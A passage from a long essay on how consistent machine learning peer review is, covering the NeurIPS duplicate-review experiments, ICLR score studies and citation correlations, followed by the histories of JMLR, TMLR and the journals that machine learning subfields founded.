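But other rules fit nearly as well. Vardi wrote in his 2017 column, *Divination By Program Committee*, that in his experience committees broadly agree on the best 10% of papers and the worst 25%, and decide the other 65% fairly randomly. At a 25% acceptance rate, two such committees would disagree on 23% of papers, and each would reject 46% of the papers the other accepted. The experiment therefore cannot show whether any papers are good enough to be certain of acceptance.

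### The 2021 repetition

By 2021, annual submissions to NeurIPS had grown more than fivefold, and many researchers believed that reviewing had become noisier. The program chairs repeated the experiment with a larger sample, without telling the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) found no sign that reviewing had become noisier. The figures for random selection below assume that each committee accepted as many papers as it actually did.

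| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by one committee | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement if random | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| The same if random | 73.8% | 77.3% |

The 23.0% figure somewhat understates disagreement because it counts 118 papers as agreement that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Huang (2026) excluded these papers in *The Review Lottery* and got 26.6%.

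Some authors also answered only the more favorable set of reviews, which could have made the two committees disagree more often. This can't explain much of the disagreement, because authors did so for only 50 papers, and the conference accepted two of them.

Many disagreements were about borderline papers. The chairs asked area chairs and senior area chairs about the 203 contested papers and got answers on 99. Respondents said the paper could have gone either way in 48% of the answers, stood by their own committee in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in only 7%. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed.

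The committees agreed least about which papers were the best. One picked 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or a "spotlight" and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that a more selective NeurIPS would probably be more arbitrary. A low acceptance rate makes the outcome for a good paper depend more on who reviews it, though it may also be a sign of quality.

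### Opinion and discussion

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to reviewers' individual opinions. They modeled each score as the sum of three parts: the quality that all the paper's reviewers see in it, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Personal opinion accounts for about half of the variation left after correcting for leniency.

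They considered this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores. But averages should correlate more strongly than single reviews, because individual opinions partly cancel out. With three reviewers per committee, the model implies a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75. The observed correlation was lower, perhaps because reviewers on the same committee had read each other's reviews and moved their scores closer together.

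Better evidence for this explanation comes from 2021, when discussion barely raised the correlation between the two NeurIPS committees, from 0.575 to 0.586. By contrast, *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports that the correlation between two reviews of the same ICLR paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 during rebuttal and discussion in 2025. Some of that rise may reflect good answers from authors. But if reviewers were mostly converging on the truth, the two NeurIPS committees should have converged as well.

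*A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the first reviewer to speak sways the discussion. The trial covered 1,544 ICML 2020 papers on which the reviewers' scores differed. For about half of the papers, the researchers asked the most favorable reviewer to open the discussion, and for the rest they asked the least favorable. ICML accepted 21% of the first group and 25% of the second, the opposite of the expected effect, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reviewers moved toward the average of the initial scores regardless of who spoke first.

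Two committees reviewing the same paper may not even notice the same things. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) reports on the public reviews of papers that NeurIPS judged twice in 2021. When a reviewer on one committee made a claim, the other committee restated it exactly only one time in eight, and made the same point at some level of detail one time in three. The sample contains only accepted papers, and reviewers may agree more about the faults of bad ones.

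### ICLR through 2027

Running a second committee takes a lot of work, so two studies in 2026 used ICLR's public scores to estimate what a second committee would decide. Huang used final scores from 2017 to 2025 and estimated that two committees would disagree on 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over those years. When tested against NeurIPS 2021 with four reviewers per committee, Huang's method estimated 21.9% disagreement, while the actual figure was 26.6%. Final scores probably make committees look more consistent than they are, because the method treats any convergence during discussion as agreement about quality.

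Arbuzov and colleagues avoided this problem by using the scores that reviewers gave before discussion, and they did find a decline. They simulated a conference that accepts the 32% of papers with the highest average scores. In 2023, a new set of reviewers would have accepted 56% of the same papers. By 2027 this had fallen to 47%, and the chance of rejecting a paper in the top tenth had risen from 13% to 25%. A paper counts as "top" if many independent reviewers would rate it highly, which is as close to true quality as scores can get.

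The decline up to 2025 came as high scores became rarer, until six in ten ratings were one of the two scores on either side of the threshold. Careless reviewing does not seem to explain it, because the ratings of any one paper were spread no more widely than in 2023. The sharper drop in 2027 came mostly from ICLR's switch to a four-point scale and a fall in reviews per paper from about four to three. In the simulation, a fifth of all papers then tied at the cutoff, and the model chose among them at random. Real area chairs can read the reviews before breaking a tie, so the actual decisions may be better than the simulated ones.

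More reviews would improve selection only slightly. Restoring the 2026 average number of reviews per paper to its earlier level would take about 33,000 more reviews, or fifty working years, and would raise the share of accepted papers that belong in the top 32% from 58.5% to 60.8%. These estimates are based on 40,458 papers with public ratings. Including early withdrawals and papers rejected without review, the total is still under 43,000, so the 60,000 submissions STOC's committee reported probably included abstracts that never became full papers.

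### Whether scores predict citations

Two committees could agree and still choose badly, for example by both accepting the papers with the longest reference lists. Cortes and Lawrence therefore counted the citations that the 2014 submissions had received after seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, review scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two accepted papers.

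They concluded that reviewers were good at spotting weak papers and poor at spotting strong ones. This goes a little too far, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation harder to see. Rejected papers with better scores may also have appeared in better venues, where more people read them. Still, given this result, a hiring committee has little reason to care how highly reviewers scored an accepted paper.

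Later results vary with the papers included. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) found a correlation of 0.10 for accepted papers at NeurIPS 2023. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) examined a sample of 126 conference papers and preprints. The ten with the highest review scores included five of the 13 most cited, where chance would give one. This is encouraging but depends on a handful of papers. Reviewers seem to do worse at predicting which work will change the direction of research. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found essentially no relationship between review scores and this kind of influence at ICLR.

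### What Vardi and Barak concluded

Vardi's 2017 column compared program committees to diviners who read tea leaves and mistake a random result for wisdom. He argued that committees treat papers as guilty until proven innocent, and proposed that they instead accept every paper unless they strongly agree to reject it. He thought this would be fairer and would reduce both resubmissions and the number of conferences competing for the same researchers.

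He estimates that committees agree to reject only the bottom quarter of papers. If ICML 2026 had rejected only that quarter, it would have accepted about 18,500 papers instead of 6,552. A stricter version would reject only papers that two committees independently reject, as NeurIPS did with the duplicated papers in 2014. That rule accepts 65 of the 166, or 39%.

The finding that reviewers recognize weak papers better than strong ones supports Vardi's rule. But a higher acceptance rate may just shift the disagreement to a different set of borderline papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated what would have happened in 2021 if the committees had also accepted the rejected papers they marked as candidates for promotion. The acceptance rate would have been 34.4%, and each committee would still have rejected 43% of the papers the other accepted. Relative to chance, the committees would have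 agreed no more than they actually did. Fewer authors would have lost out, though, which was a large part of Vardi's aim. But an employer would learn very little from an acceptance at a conference that takes three-quarters of its submissions.

Barak thought the 2014 results were unsurprising, since Cortes and Lawrence had predicted disagreement rates of 25% and 20%. He thought the results confirmed that peer review is partly subjective, which he saw as a reason to keep changing the judges. Cortes and Lawrence similarly argued that if committees are bound to make mistakes, it is better for them to make different ones, because otherwise the same kind of paper could be rejected every time.

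This is a good defense of rotation, but rotation helps only authors who have time to wait. Of the papers that one committee rejected, the other would have accepted 17.5% in 2014 and 14.9% in 2021. Most rejected papers would therefore be rejected again unless their authors improved them or chose an easier venue.

New reviewers also need to judge a resubmitted paper without being influenced by its earlier rejection. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) reports another ICML 2020 experiment, in which 133 junior researchers reviewed 19 unpublished papers. Those told a paper was a resubmission scored it 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale. Experienced reviewers may be less easily influenced, but ICLR's public record of rejected papers, though useful to readers, could count against an author at the next conference.

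Rotation also requires a large supply of reviewers. The ICML organizers invited the 52 junior researchers who had written the best reviews in that trial to join the real committee, and gave each a senior mentor. *Experiments with the ICML 2020 Peer-Review Process* reports that area chairs said 30% of the reviews by this group exceeded expectations, compared with 14% for the regular pool. This is little evidence about untested novices, but it suggests that conferences could find good new reviewers by selecting and training them.

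### Citations to conferences and journals

None of this shows that journals would choose better. Researchers have mostly compared conferences and journals by counting citations, with conflicting results. In a 2010 study of the ACM's digital library, Jilin Chen and Joseph Konstan found that papers at conferences with acceptance rates of 30% or less were cited at least as often as those in ACM journals, according to the abstract quoted by UMBC. Freyne and colleagues found that papers at leading conferences only matched those in mid-ranking journals.

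Franceschet (2010), in *The role of conference publications in computer science*, favored journals and advised authors who wanted impact to publish a few polished articles there. An earlier comparison of two conferences and three journals in database research favored the conferences. The results may differ because Franceschet relied on the Web of Science, as *Analyzing the State of Computer Science Research with the DBLP Discovery Dataset* (2022) points out, while the earlier comparison used Google Scholar.

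The largest of these comparisons helps reconcile them. Vrettas and Sanderson analyzed citations to more than 195,000 conference papers and 108,000 journal papers. A few elite conferences had the highest citation rate per paper of any kind of venue, but conferences as a whole did no better than journals. More recently, *Impact Factors for Computer Science Conferences* (2023) calculated journal-style impact factors for 88 top conferences from more than 40,000 publications, and found that some matched those of high-ranking journals. Conferences will therefore compare better with journals in a study of only the top conferences than in one that includes hundreds of minor ones.

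Citation counts cannot show which system selects papers more reliably. The best conferences attract the best submissions, so their papers might be highly cited even if the committees chose at random among the good ones. People also read famous venues more, which raises the citations of whatever appears there. Citation counts miss uses outside research, such as adoption by companies. Halpern and Parkes's objections about fads and correctness apply to citation counts too.

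### Agreement among journal referees

The direct evidence on journals comes from other fields and is not reassuring. In an experiment published in 1982, Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted articles to psychology journals that had recently published them, using invented names and institutions. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed. Nine articles went through review again, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for "serious methodological flaws," as *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts. A journal that rejects 80% of its submissions would reject about seven out of nine at random. The invented institutions may also have counted against the articles, so the experiment cannot separate inconsistency from prejudice. Rothwell and Martyn found in 2000 that referees in clinical neuroscience agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

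These results show that journal referees can disagree as much as conference reviewers, but the results are weaker evidence about final decisions. Because journals allow revisions, two referees who disagree about a flaw may both be satisfied once the author repairs it. Conference reviewers may miss the flaw. Dudík mentions a test at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an error that the experimenters had planted.

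Nobody seems to have repeated the NeurIPS experiment at a computing journal, so it is unknown whether these advantages make journal decisions more consistent. An editor-in-chief could repeat it by sending a tenth of new submissions to two action editors, each with separate referees, and comparing the decisions and the revised papers.

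## The journals that machine learning founded: JMLR and TMLR

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, but they have also founded their own general journals. The first, *Machine Learning*, appeared in 1986, when the field was small and had few places to publish. In 2000, researchers in the field started the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) because *Machine Learning* cost too much to read. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) opened in 2022 for authors who wanted reviews as fast as a conference's without conference deadlines.

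### A journal for a young field

In 1980, machine learning researchers began holding summer workshops every two years, a series that grew into ICML. Six years later they had a journal, with Pat Langley of the University of California, Irvine, as founding editor. *On Machine Learning* (Langley, 1986), published in the first issue, explained why they needed one. *Artificial Intelligence* and *Cognitive Science* already published work on learning, but less than one would expect from such an active field. Langley hoped that a separate journal would encourage good research and strengthen the sense of community. He argued that it would not split up AI, as some readers might object, because nobody could study learning without also studying how a system represents knowledge and performs tasks, which would keep the new field connected to the old ones.

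Langley thought machine learning was as hard to define as AI itself, and offered to describe only its "central tendency," which might change. The field favored symbolic methods over numerical ones in 1986, and it now does the opposite. The four papers in the first issue ranged from a survey of decision trees to a computer model of how early chemists made their discoveries.

Langley also told authors what a good paper should contain. He expected most papers to describe a running program that got better over time, but "yet another program" was not enough. Authors also had to draw out principles that applied beyond it. He asked them to use established terms and to state their goals, because some wanted to model people and others to build expert systems. He encouraged replications if they turned up something new.

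The founders started the journal before the field had agreed on its methods, and they expected it to help form the field's standards. They had an advantage that some new fields lack, because machine learning had grown out of AI and cognitive psychology, which already had journals and experienced referees.

### The break with the publisher

Fifteen years later, a university paid $1,050 a year for *Machine Learning* and an individual paid $120. Its publisher, the Dutch company Kluwer, held the copyright to the articles. According to a 2001 *Boston Globe* article that JMLR reproduces in its history, authors could wait up to a year to see their work in print and were not allowed to post it on their own web pages.

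Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist at MIT, had by then started an alternative, JMLR. Its inspiration was the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR), which Steven Minton had founded in 1993 and which was free to read online. Kaelbling's team put up JMLR's website in June 2000 and announced the journal that August, promising authors reviews within six weeks. Its first papers included some that authors had asked to transfer from *Machine Learning*.

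In October 2001, forty members of *Machine Learning*'s editorial board, about two-thirds of it, publicly resigned. They included Geoffrey Hinton; Yoshua Bengio, who later helped create ICLR; and Andrew McCallum, whose group later built OpenReview. In the letter announcing the resignations, *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*, Jordan (2001) recalled that papers had not circulated easily in the 1980s, so a young field had been lucky to find a commercial publisher. He argued that the internet could now circulate them, so subscriptions only kept readers out, and that authors, who received none of the revenue, should at least get the widest possible distribution. The editors of a logic programming journal had set a precedent in 1999 by resigning to join a cheaper one.

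JMLR offered authors much better terms. They kept the copyright, could distribute their articles electronically without limit, and could license them to other publishers after they appeared in JMLR. In return, they only had to credit first publication to JMLR and MIT Press, which printed the paper edition. Readers could access the articles online for free.

Kluwer (2001) replied that *Machine Learning* had been the field's premier venue for 15 years and that its prestige was "unequalled." Robert Holte, the editor of *Machine Learning*, supported the new journal but told the *Boston Globe* that famous names on a board could not replace a track record. Shai Ben-David, a board member who had not resigned, worried that standards would suffer because, without the page limits of print, an online journal's editors would always be tempted to accept another paper.

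Holte's objection did not hold for long. In the citation rankings for 2002, JMLR came first among 74 AI journals. A new journal that has published few papers can rank misleadingly high, but ten years later JMLR was still eighth of 108, while *Machine Learning* had fallen to 33rd. Kaelbling had given the most likely explanation in 2001: "It's the same people doing the same work." JMLR's editors already had strong reputations, so the journal did not have to build its own slowly.

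Ben-David's fear did not come true either. Pedregosa, Maharaj and colleagues (2022) reported in *Retrospectives from 20 Years of JMLR* that the journal's acceptance rate fell from 33% in 2007 to 17%, well below the roughly one in four at the main conferences. JMLR sets no target rate and has no limit on pages or poster boards. They credited a constant effort to maintain quality as submissions grew, but weaker submissions or overworked editors would also lower the rate.

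### What JMLR cost

Yann LeCun held up JMLR as a model, but a publisher, Kent Anderson, refused to believe that it could be free to both authors and readers. He told LeCun, "You seem to believe in fairies." The computer scientist Stuart Shieber then estimated the journal's costs. *An efficient journal* (Shieber, 2012) put the total at less than $10,000 for almost 1,000 articles, or about $10 each. Kaelbling corrected one of the figures, which lowered the estimate to $6.50. Shieber compared this with the $5,000 per article that scholarly publishers took in on average.

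JMLR saved money by doing without most of what publishers charge for. Its editors were unpaid and wrote their own submission software. MIT lent the journal a web server worth tens of dollars a month. Authors typeset their own articles, and the only copy-editing was light corrections by reviewers. The largest expense was an accountant for the nonprofit's tax forms.

Shieber, whose one-person company, Microtome, printed and sold JMLR's paper edition, knew the finances well but was not a neutral observer. The estimate also leaves out the losses of MIT Press, which printed the journal before Microtome and stopped at the end of 2004 because it was losing too much money. Those losses matter more to the cost of a printed journal than to that of an online one. Anderson made a different objection, that JMLR's nonprofit had lost its tax-exempt status because nobody filed the paperwork on time. Kaelbling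 admitted to having lost track of it. A paid staff would probably have avoided this, though the lapse evidently did the journal little harm.

The larger omission from the $6.50 figure is volunteers' time. If three referees spend five hours each on every submission, and the journal accepts 27% of submissions, the rate Anderson gave for JMLR, then each published article takes about 55 hours of unpaid reviewing. Commercial journals also use unpaid reviewers, so Shieber's comparison with them is fair. But a group planning a new journal would need a great deal of work from people who are hard to replace, even though it would need little money.

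JMLR's later history supports this. By 2022 its one paid worker was a part-time editorial assistant, and its website would have cost about $100 a month to host. Meanwhile, the average action editor's load grew from 4.5 submissions in 2010 to 11.7 in 2020. In 2021, the median wait for first reports on papers sent out for review was 187 days, more than four times the six weeks JMLR had promised in 2000.

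### JMLR and the conferences

JMLR soon began publishing conference and workshop proceedings as well. In 2006 Neil Lawrence, who later helped run the first NeurIPS consistency experiment, wanted to publish the proceedings of a small workshop. Lawrence (2015), in *Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, recalled that the publisher Springer sent a dismissive note and quoted a prohibitive price. He turned to JMLR, and Kaelbling asked him to launch a proceedings series. Since 2007 the series has given workshops and conferences the same free online publication that JMLR gives its authors.

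In 2013 JMLR also agreed to publish a special issue of papers from the new ICLR, and it let top conferences set up tracks that sent papers straight to the journal. JMLR required time for a round of revisions, and the area chair in charge also had to be a JMLR action editor.

The editors had solved the problem of price for both journals and conferences, so researchers who objected to expensive subscriptions had no reason to leave conferences for a journal.

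### How TMLR reviews a paper

TMLR's founding editors, Raia Hadsell, Kyunghyun Cho and Hugo Larochelle, were responding to complaints about the conferences, including their exclusivity and slow decisions. They set up the journal within JMLR's nonprofit and opened it in March 2022. It charges no fees and takes conference-length papers.

Authors upload an anonymous manuscript to OpenReview and suggest an action editor. An editor-in-chief assigns one within a week. The action editor then has a week to reject the paper outright, for instance because it overlaps with the authors' published work, or send it out for review. If it goes to review, the paper becomes public and the action editor picks at least three reviewers. Anyone else may volunteer to review it, subject to the editor's approval.

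Reviewers have two weeks for a paper of up to 12 pages and four weeks for a longer one, and should never have more than one paper at a time. They do not recommend a decision at first, so that they keep an open mind. The authors see each report when it arrives, but the other reviewers and the public see the reports only after all three are in, which keeps the reports independent.

Discussion then lasts two to four weeks. Authors can reply and upload new versions as often as they like, while a conference typically allows a short response. The reviewers then make recommendations, and the action editor should decide within a week. TMLR aims to finish the whole process in about nine weeks, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The editor can accept the paper, ask for minor revisions or reject it, with or without an invitation to resubmit after major changes. Accepted papers appear as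 soon as the editor has checked the final version. Rejected papers also stay public, but they are anonymous unless their authors choose to reveal their names.

TMLR accepts or rejects a paper based on two questions. The first, and the more important according to its *Acceptance Criteria*, is whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the paper's claims. Authors whose claims go beyond their evidence can run more experiments or claim less. TMLR reviewers should not hold the smaller claim against them, though a conference reviewer might.

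The other question for reviewers is whether some of TMLR's readers would be interested in the findings, and whether the paper explains them clearly. Reviewers who are unsure whether anyone would be interested should assume that someone would. They may not reject a paper because its method is not new enough or does not beat the best score on a benchmark. The editors deliberately avoid the words "significant," "impactful" and "novel." A systematic replication with useful lessons would pass, but a class report that reruns someone else's experiments and offers no general lessons would still fail. JMLR's instructions to authors, by contrast, allow the board to turn away a paper whose audience is too narrow.

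These criteria address Fortnow's complaint that committees prefer safe papers, because one skeptic can no longer block a sound paper by calling it unimportant. They may also make reviewers more consistent, since whether an experiment supports a claim is a narrower question than whether the result is important. But nobody seems to have tested this by sending the same TMLR submissions to two sets of reviewers.

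The criteria had a weakness that became apparent only when AI made sound, modest papers easy to produce. When a sound paper took months of work, that effort discouraged people from writing about trivial questions. TMLR's demand for more ambitious projects from January 2027 restores some of the judgment about importance that its founders had tried to remove.

### Certifications and conference places

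TMLR's editors still mark the papers they think important, but they do this separately from acceptance. A Featured certification is roughly equivalent to being selected for a talk at a leading conference. An Outstanding certification is like a best-paper award, but the editors can give it a year or more after publication, when they know more about what the paper led to. Conference program committees have to choose their best papers before anyone has used them, and the two NeurIPS committees in 2021 agreed on very few. Other TMLR certifications mark surveys, replications, and papers by the journal's best reviewers. The last of these gives people some reward for reviewing well.

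Outside groups can award certifications too. When the journal opened, *TMLR is now accepting submissions* (Hadsell, Cho and Larochelle, 2022) invited workshops and small conferences to appoint guest editors who would certify papers on a special topic. Several small conferences have since made such arrangements. This resembles LeCun's proposal to let many groups endorse the same paper, except that TMLR's own editors first check that the paper is sound.

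The large conferences gradually began to let authors present TMLR papers. For its 2024 meeting, ICLR invited presentations of papers that TMLR had certified as Featured or Outstanding. For 2025, ICLR planned to invite about 100 TMLR papers, including some with neither certification, and 75 were selected. In October 2025, TMLR joined a common track for NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. Engelhardt, Larochelle and Murray set out its rules in *The NeurIPS/ICLR/ICML Journal-to-Conference Track*. Authors can ask to present a recent JMLR or TMLR paper at one of the three conferences, usually as a poster, without another review. The paper does not enter the conference's proceedings, and it cannot be an extension of an earlier conference paper.

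Each conference set aside 150 places for 2026. The total of 450 is about 2% of the number of papers the three accepted through their main tracks that year. Still, 150 is more than NeurIPS had offered before. Its 2025 meeting featured 34 journal papers: 14 from JMLR, 20 from the *Annals of Statistics* and none from TMLR (NeurIPS, 2025).

To qualify for this track, a TMLR paper also needs a Featured or Outstanding certification, or one created for the track. The last depends on whether the paper's reviewers and action editor consider it suitable for the conferences. TMLR publishes papers without judging their importance, but a place on the conference program requires that judgment.

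### Submissions, delays and reviewers

The TMLR figures below are for 2024 and come from the *2024 TMLR Annual Report* by Cho, Kamath and colleagues (2024). The JMLR figures are for 2021 and come from Pedregosa and colleagues.

| | JMLR, 2021 | TMLR, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | not reported | about 150 a month |
| Papers published | 290 | 908 |
| Acceptance rate | 17% | 51% |
| Median wait | 187 days to first reviews | 97 days to decision |
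| Reviewers | 1,938 | 2,026 |
| Action editors | 133 | 418 |

TMLR's acceptance rate rises to 69% excluding papers that authors withdrew or editors rejected without review. Its median wait covers only papers of up to 12 pages, and longer ones took 113 days. JMLR's papers are often much longer than 12 pages, which explains part of the difference in speed.

JMLR's output and acceptance rate imply that it received about 1,700 submissions a year, close to TMLR's 1,800. TMLR published three times as many papers because its acceptance criteria were less demanding.

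TMLR reached decisions faster than NeurIPS, which took 126 days in 2024, but it would have taken only 60 to 70 days if every editor and reviewer had met the deadlines. The median time to a decision had also risen by six days since 2023. Cho and colleagues suspected the cause was that responsive reviewers were hard to find, a frequent complaint from action editors that year.

TMLR seems to have enough reviewers on its list. Its 1,800 submissions a year need three reviews each, or 5,400 in total, and 2,026 reviewers at the default quota of six could write more than 12,000. But some will know nothing about a given paper's topic, and others have lowered their quotas or do not answer. The pool also shrank slightly in 2024, although TMLR had invited every first author it had published to become a reviewer.

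The number of action editors limited TMLR more than the number of reviewers did. Hadsell and colleagues warned in 2022 that 150 action editors and 1,500 reviewers could handle only 150 submissions a month. That was the most the editors could take at 12 papers a year each, while the reviewers could have covered 250 a month. When submissions reached 150 a month in 2024, TMLR ran short of action editors halfway through the year, even though it had started with about 200. It found more by writing to NeurIPS area chairs and senior area chairs who had published in the journal.

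*How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, an outside analysis of 5,844 submissions, found that decisions regularly came later than the journal's guidelines specified. The rejection rate was 27% for the fastest group of papers and 31% for those that waited 75 to 100 days, a difference small enough to be chance. The analysis concluded that the extra time was pure delay. The similar rates do suggest that editors were not simply taking longer over bad papers. But slower reviewers might ask for better experiments before accepting a paper, and the rejection rate would not show that.

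TMLR also limits its volunteers' workload by pausing its rolling submissions. It stopped taking papers for about five weeks from 2 December 2025, as it had the previous winter.

### Why the conferences stayed dominant

JMLR took authors and prestige from another journal, but it did not offer the audience or the decision by a known date that drew people to conferences. An author who submitted a paper to JMLR in 2021 would typically have waited longer for the first reviews than NeurIPS takes to reach a final decision. JMLR, unlike TMLR, also accepts extended versions of conference papers, so many authors could publish at a conference first and in JMLR afterward.

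TMLR is harder to explain, because it offers conference-length papers, anonymous review and faster decisions. Suppose an author resubmits a paper to the same venue until it is accepted, with the same chance each time. At TMLR's 51% acceptance rate and 97 days per attempt, acceptance would take a little over six months on average. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives NeurIPS's acceptance rate as 24.52%. At 126 days per attempt, acceptance there would take about 17 months on average, even without any wait for the next deadline. The two venues attract different papers, so the real gap could be smaller, but an author who only wanted a sound paper certified would do better at TMLR.

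Most authors evidently also want a publication that helps them get hired. Employers use acceptance rates as a shortcut, and a venue that accepts half of its submissions gives them little help in choosing among candidates. TMLR's acceptance criterion is fairer to modest work, but it makes an acceptance less valuable on a CV. The NeurIPS experiments suggest that employers trust conference acceptances too much, but a student looking for a job still has to deal with what employers believe now.

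Official recognition also took time. Some authors told TMLR that their universities counted only papers in certain databases, so they could publish in the journal and get no credit for it. The editors recalled that these universities were in South America and Europe. Scopus, one of the largest databases, approved TMLR in January 2025, almost three years after the journal opened.

Even if authors had wanted to move to TMLR all at once, it could not have handled their papers. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025. To handle that many at its default quotas, TMLR would need about 1,800 action editors and 10,800 reviewers, which is more than four times as many action editors and more than five times as many reviewers as it had in 2024. Most of them would have to come from NeurIPS's own reviewers.

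TMLR had still published more than 1,735 papers by the end of 2024, and its submissions had grown by half in a year. Researchers in a small field can also use it without founding a journal, by recruiting guest editors to certify papers on their subject. This would work best for experiments, mathematical results and surveys. TMLR's scope is the computational and mathematical study of learning, so a philosophical argument about what an AI system ought to value would need another venue.

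## Which machine learning subfields founded journals, and why most did not

JMLR and TMLR publish work from every part of machine learning. Researchers in a single subfield can also found their own journal, but few seem to have done so. In the table below, a journal counts if researchers or their society founded it for one subfield, and if authors can publish in it without taking part in a particular conference. The table includes computer vision and computational linguistics, two neighboring fields that now depend heavily on machine learning. Ages are approximate and are counted from an early landmark, such as the first mathematical model of a neuron in 1943, or from the first workshops.

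| Subfield | Venue | First year | Founders | Age of subfield | Counts as a journal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | *Neural Networks* | 1987 or 1988 | Stephen Grossberg | 45 years | Yes |
| Neural networks | *Neural Computation* | 1989 | Terrence Sejnowski | 45 years | Yes |
| Computer vision | *International Journal of Computer Vision* | 1987 | Rodney Brooks and Takeo Kanade | 25 years | Yes |
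| Learning theory | COLT | 1988 | David Haussler and Leonard Pitt | 5 years | No |
| Computational linguistics | *Transactions of the ACL* | 2012 | Association for Computational Linguistics | 50 years | Yes |
| Deep learning | ICLR | 2013 | Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio | 7 years | No |
| Interactive explanation | *Distill* | 2017 | Chris Olah and Shan Carter | A few years | Yes |
| Fairness | FAccT | 2018 | Researchers from earlier workshops | 4 years | No |
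| Automated machine learning | AutoML conference | 2022 | Frank Hutter and colleagues | 8 years | No |
| Causal learning | CLeaR | 2022 | Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues | 30 years | No |
| Data-centric machine learning | *Journal of Data-centric Machine Learning Research* | 2023 | Newsha Ardalani and colleagues | 5 years | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | RLC and its journal | 2024 | Amy Zhang and colleagues | 43 years | No |
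| Language modeling | COLM | 2024 | Researchers at universities and companies | 6 years | No |

Five of the twelve subfields founded a journal, including three of the nine whose entries date from after 2010. Of those three, computational linguistics had already had a journal since 1974, and another founded *Distill*, which stopped taking new papers in 2021.

These proportions probably make journals look more common than they are, because the list began with known journals and then added subfields without one. The list also omits many subfields, including medical imaging, where researchers founded a free machine learning journal in 2020, and robot learning, where researchers founded a conference in 2017. Subfields have rarely founded journals since 2000, but in the late 1980s three of these journals appeared within about two years, soon after *Machine Learning*.

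A subfield's age does not predict whether it founded a journal or a conference. Reinforcement learning was more than forty years old when its researchers started a conference, while researchers who study datasets started a journal after only about five years of holding workshops.

### The journals of the 1980s

Neural network researchers needed a journal because existing ones would not consider their work. Grossberg built mathematical models of how brains learn. In *Towards building a neural networks community* (Grossberg, 2010), he recalled that editors of psychology and vision journals routinely returned his papers without review, saying they did not publish "that sort of thing." He replied that it made little sense to publish data but not the models that could explain them. He founded *Neural Networks* in response. Grossberg dated its first issue to 1987, but dblp's *Neural Networks, Volume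 1* gives 1988.

He saw the journal as compatible with conferences. In 1987 he also chaired a neural network conference in San Diego that drew almost 2,000 people, and founded a society that gained 3,071 members in 14 months. NeurIPS first met that November, according to Caltech Magazine's *How Caltech Launched a Leading AI Conference*. Sejnowski, the founding editor of *Neural Computation*, became president of the foundation that runs NeurIPS, according to The Transmitter's *Terrence Sejnowski*. The same small group ran both journals and conferences.

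Computer vision was better established. Character recognition researchers had held a conference in 1962, and the field had a textbook by 1969, according to lecture slides from the University of Illinois. The first issue of the *International Journal of Computer Vision* appeared in March 1987, according to dblp's listing for Volume 1. It included a paper by David Lowe, who later published the full account of SIFT in the journal.

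The researchers who founded these journals did not all keep control of them. Elsevier publishes *Neural Networks* and Springer publishes the vision journal. Their founders, like those of *Machine Learning*, needed someone to print and mail a journal.

### A society's journal and a journal for data

The next journal in the table after *Neural Computation* came more than twenty years later, from a society. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) announced at its 2011 business meeting that it would start *Transactions of the ACL* (TACL). In *New ACL journal Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics (TACL)*, Dagan described it as another route to the society's annual conference. Authors would submit conference-length papers, get a fast journal-style review, and receive a slot to present their work if the journal accepted it. They could decline the slot, which is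 why TACL counts under the rule above. As at VLDB's journal, an editor can ask authors to revise and resubmit, and authors can submit on the first day of any month.

Setting up the journal took a lot of work even with a society's support. According to ACL's *2012Q1 Reports* (2012), the editors, Michael Collins and Dekang Lin, began regular phone meetings in September 2011. They wrote a proposal covering everything from page lengths and anonymity to the budget, then revised it for a steering committee and again for the society's executive, which approved it in December. They then had to arrange submission software and a website. The journal opened on 1 May 2012, eight months after their first phone meeting. Collins and Lin (2012) reported in *2012Q3 Reports* that they had recruited 35 action editors and close to 200 reviewers by July.

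The *Journal of Data-centric Machine Learning Research* (DMLR) publishes work on datasets, benchmarks and methods for making them. In their announcement, its founders complained that the field's main outlet, a special track at NeurIPS, had accepted just 36.46% of its submissions in 2022 and ran only once a year, so researchers had to wait another year to resubmit rejected papers. They also wanted room for longer papers and special issues, and a scope that included the science of making datasets as well as the finished datasets.

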